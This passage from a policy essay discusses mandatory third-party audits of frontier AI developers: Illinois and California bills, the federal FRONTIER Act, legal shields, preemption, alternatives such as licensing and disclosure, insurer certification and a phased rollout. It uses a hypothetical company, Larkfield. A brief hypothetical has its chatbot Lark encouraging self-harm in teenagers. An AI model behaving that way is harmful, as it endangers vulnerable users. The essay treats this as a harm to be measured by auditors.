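A harder problem is that auditors who train at Anthropic and OpenAI may come to expect every developer to have the same committees and documents. A company of 80 people might control its model well with two engineers and a locked server, but still fail an audit because it had no "safety advisory group". Lehane wants the leading laboratories to develop industry standards together, which could make this worse. A public body should set the criteria, consult smaller developers and specify what a control must achieve without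 prescribing how a company is organised.

### Everyday harms

Audits under the Illinois act will cover catastrophes but not discrimination, emotional dependence or bad medical advice. In 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with those of frontier models, which it called speculative and remote but possibly catastrophic. Since the Hugging Face attack, "speculative" no longer seems accurate, at least for hacking. But the common harms remain, and few people can work on both kinds of risk.

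Common harms may be easier to audit than catastrophic risks because they happen often enough to count. An auditor could read 10,000 of Lark's conversations with teenagers and count how often it encouraged self-harm. California's SB 1119, another bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would require independent audits of companion chatbots that children use. Separate audits of this kind, with child psychologists instead of biosecurity experts, make more sense than one team covering everything. CDT's warning about scope applies to them too, since New York's hiring audits appear to have covered too little to change what employers did.

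### Audits in exchange for legal protection

Early versions of SB 813 would have let developers volunteer for certification in a risk area, such as children's safety, in return for some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, argued that certified companies would be less risky than the industry standard.

Suppose a certified Lark gave a teenager advice that led to a serious injury, and the family sued for negligence. Normally, the family would have to prove that Larkfield was careless. Under the early bill, the court would have presumed that Larkfield had taken reasonable care, and most of the evidence against that presumption would be in Larkfield's files. If the certifier had missed the fault, its mistake would have made the family's case harder to win.

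A legal shield makes some sense as a reward for voluntary certification, because companies need a reason to volunteer, but a mandate makes it unnecessary. Legislators removed the shield from SB 813 before it became law, and Anthropic says compliance should bring no immunity or presumption. OpenAI objects to "blanket" protection, which leaves room for something narrower. Courts could treat the audit report as evidence that either side may use. Larkfield could cite a favourable finding about its filters, and the family could cite a repair that was six months late.

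### Audits in exchange for state law

Some supporters of federal audits would give up state laws to get them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no". Mowshowitz, however, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that such a deal might be acceptable in principle if the details were good.

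Better details have already persuaded one critic to support the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge criticised the draft but now backs the bill, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases.

The November revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but if Congress overrides state audit requirements, there could be a gap before federal audits begin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, objects that the proposal's most important requirements, including audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. The gap could therefore be long. Congress could prevent it by keeping each state's audit requirement in force until the companies it covers have published their first federal audit reports.

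### What the alternatives do better

| Alternative | What it can do that an audit cannot | Its weakness at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Published disclosures | Let anyone examine the company's reasoning | Larkfield could publish the 54 per cent and leave out four other runs |
| Government testing | Use classified knowledge and staff whom no developer pays | Officials might test Lark thoroughly and never see the research model |
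| Liability | Compensate victims, even for harms that no auditor thought of | It works after the disaster, and Larkfield could pay only part of the bill |
| Licensing of models | Keep a dangerous model off the market | Officials would need a pass mark that nobody has yet agreed on |

Disclosure is the cheapest option. When SB 53 came into force, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. A few weeks later, Anthropic openly dropped its own commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Disclosure let people see and criticise the change but did not prevent it. By June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

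Government testers could be more independent than any auditor a developer hires, but the public has to know what they did. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework that officials use for voluntary reviews of frontier models. If the criteria are secret, customers learn very little from a favourable review. Another weakness, in OpenAI's version of mandatory testing, is that the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was short of staff.

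Licensing is the only one of the four that reliably stops a release in advance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic likens AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz (2026). The comparison with medicines supports licensing more directly than audits, because drug companies run their own trials and the regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. The power to block releases could also let officials favour one company over another. Anthropic therefore suggests limits, such as making the agency go to court and letting it act only on listed violations, including an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Officials then could not block a model on their own judgement of the risk, so licensing would depend on good evaluators.

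Another suggestion is a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could write rules faster than a government department, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises concerns about its incentives if the industry pays for it.

### Could insurers and customers do it instead?

Brundage, who advised OpenAI before founding AVERI, has discussed using insurance, procurement and investors to spread audits without a law (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). One precedent is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as data security. No general American law requires these reports, but software companies commonly buy them because their customers ask for them.

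The insurer AIUC is trying to build on that habit with AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. AIUC and the accountants' professional body offer a joint product that adds AIUC-1 certification to a SOC 2 examination. Because it covers agents that businesses use, it could help a bank find out whether an assistant built on Lark leaks account details, but it would not show whether Larkfield's research model is dangerous. The product is also new, and we don't yet know how many companies will buy it.

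Evidence of demand from other customers is weak. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* reports that organisations buying AI have usually seen a demonstration, a benchmark report and the seller's claims, but no independent evidence. Resaro sells such evidence, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

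Governments could quickly create demand for audits through their own purchasing. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This rule would put pressure on any developer that wants government contracts, but a developer could meet it by having one product tested, without an audit of the company. Developers that sell only to consumers could ignore it.

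The clearest example of voluntary adoption so far is the work of embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI. It began after the Hugging Face attack, while politicians were threatening new laws, so it is poor evidence of what pressure from insurers or customers would achieve alone. These two companies also already worked with evaluators more regularly than any others. Voluntary adoption can improve audits at willing companies, but a mandate is mainly meant for companies that would not volunteer.

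### At once or in stages?

Anthropic would give developers six months to engage an evaluator, though it concedes that there is no mature auditing profession. That deadline would be very tight. If twelve developers all needed a specialist team by the same date, the last few would have to hire whoever was available, and the public might not be able to tell their audits from good ones.

Waiting for the audit profession to mature before requiring audits could slow its growth, because firms have little reason to train specialists for a duty that legislators may abandon, as California's did in 2025. A fixed date in law would give firms a reason to hire. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, told the Washington Examiner that not relying on independent verifiers was riskier than relying on them. Soder, writing for the European think tank interface, recommends grants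 and competitions to build up private assessors, and says governments should also explore expanding their own testing teams.

Some states have begun to prepare. California's AB 1405, which also became law in 2026, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. This should keep out impostors, but slow registration could worsen the shortage of auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, and its lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

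A mandate could start with the duties that need the fewest specialists:

- **Immediately:** developers keep the records an auditor would need, and protect staff who speak to auditors.
- **After one year:** the largest developers have compliance audits, mostly by accounting firms with technical help.
- **After two years:** specialists assess the adequacy of safeguards on the most capable models, including those in internal use.
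- **After three years:** every developer above the threshold has both kinds of review, and a second team repeats part of the work.

The dates are only a suggestion, but the law itself should set them. If biosecurity experts were still scarce after two years, the regulator could postpone the biosecurity part of the assessment for a few months, publish its reasons and let the rest go ahead.
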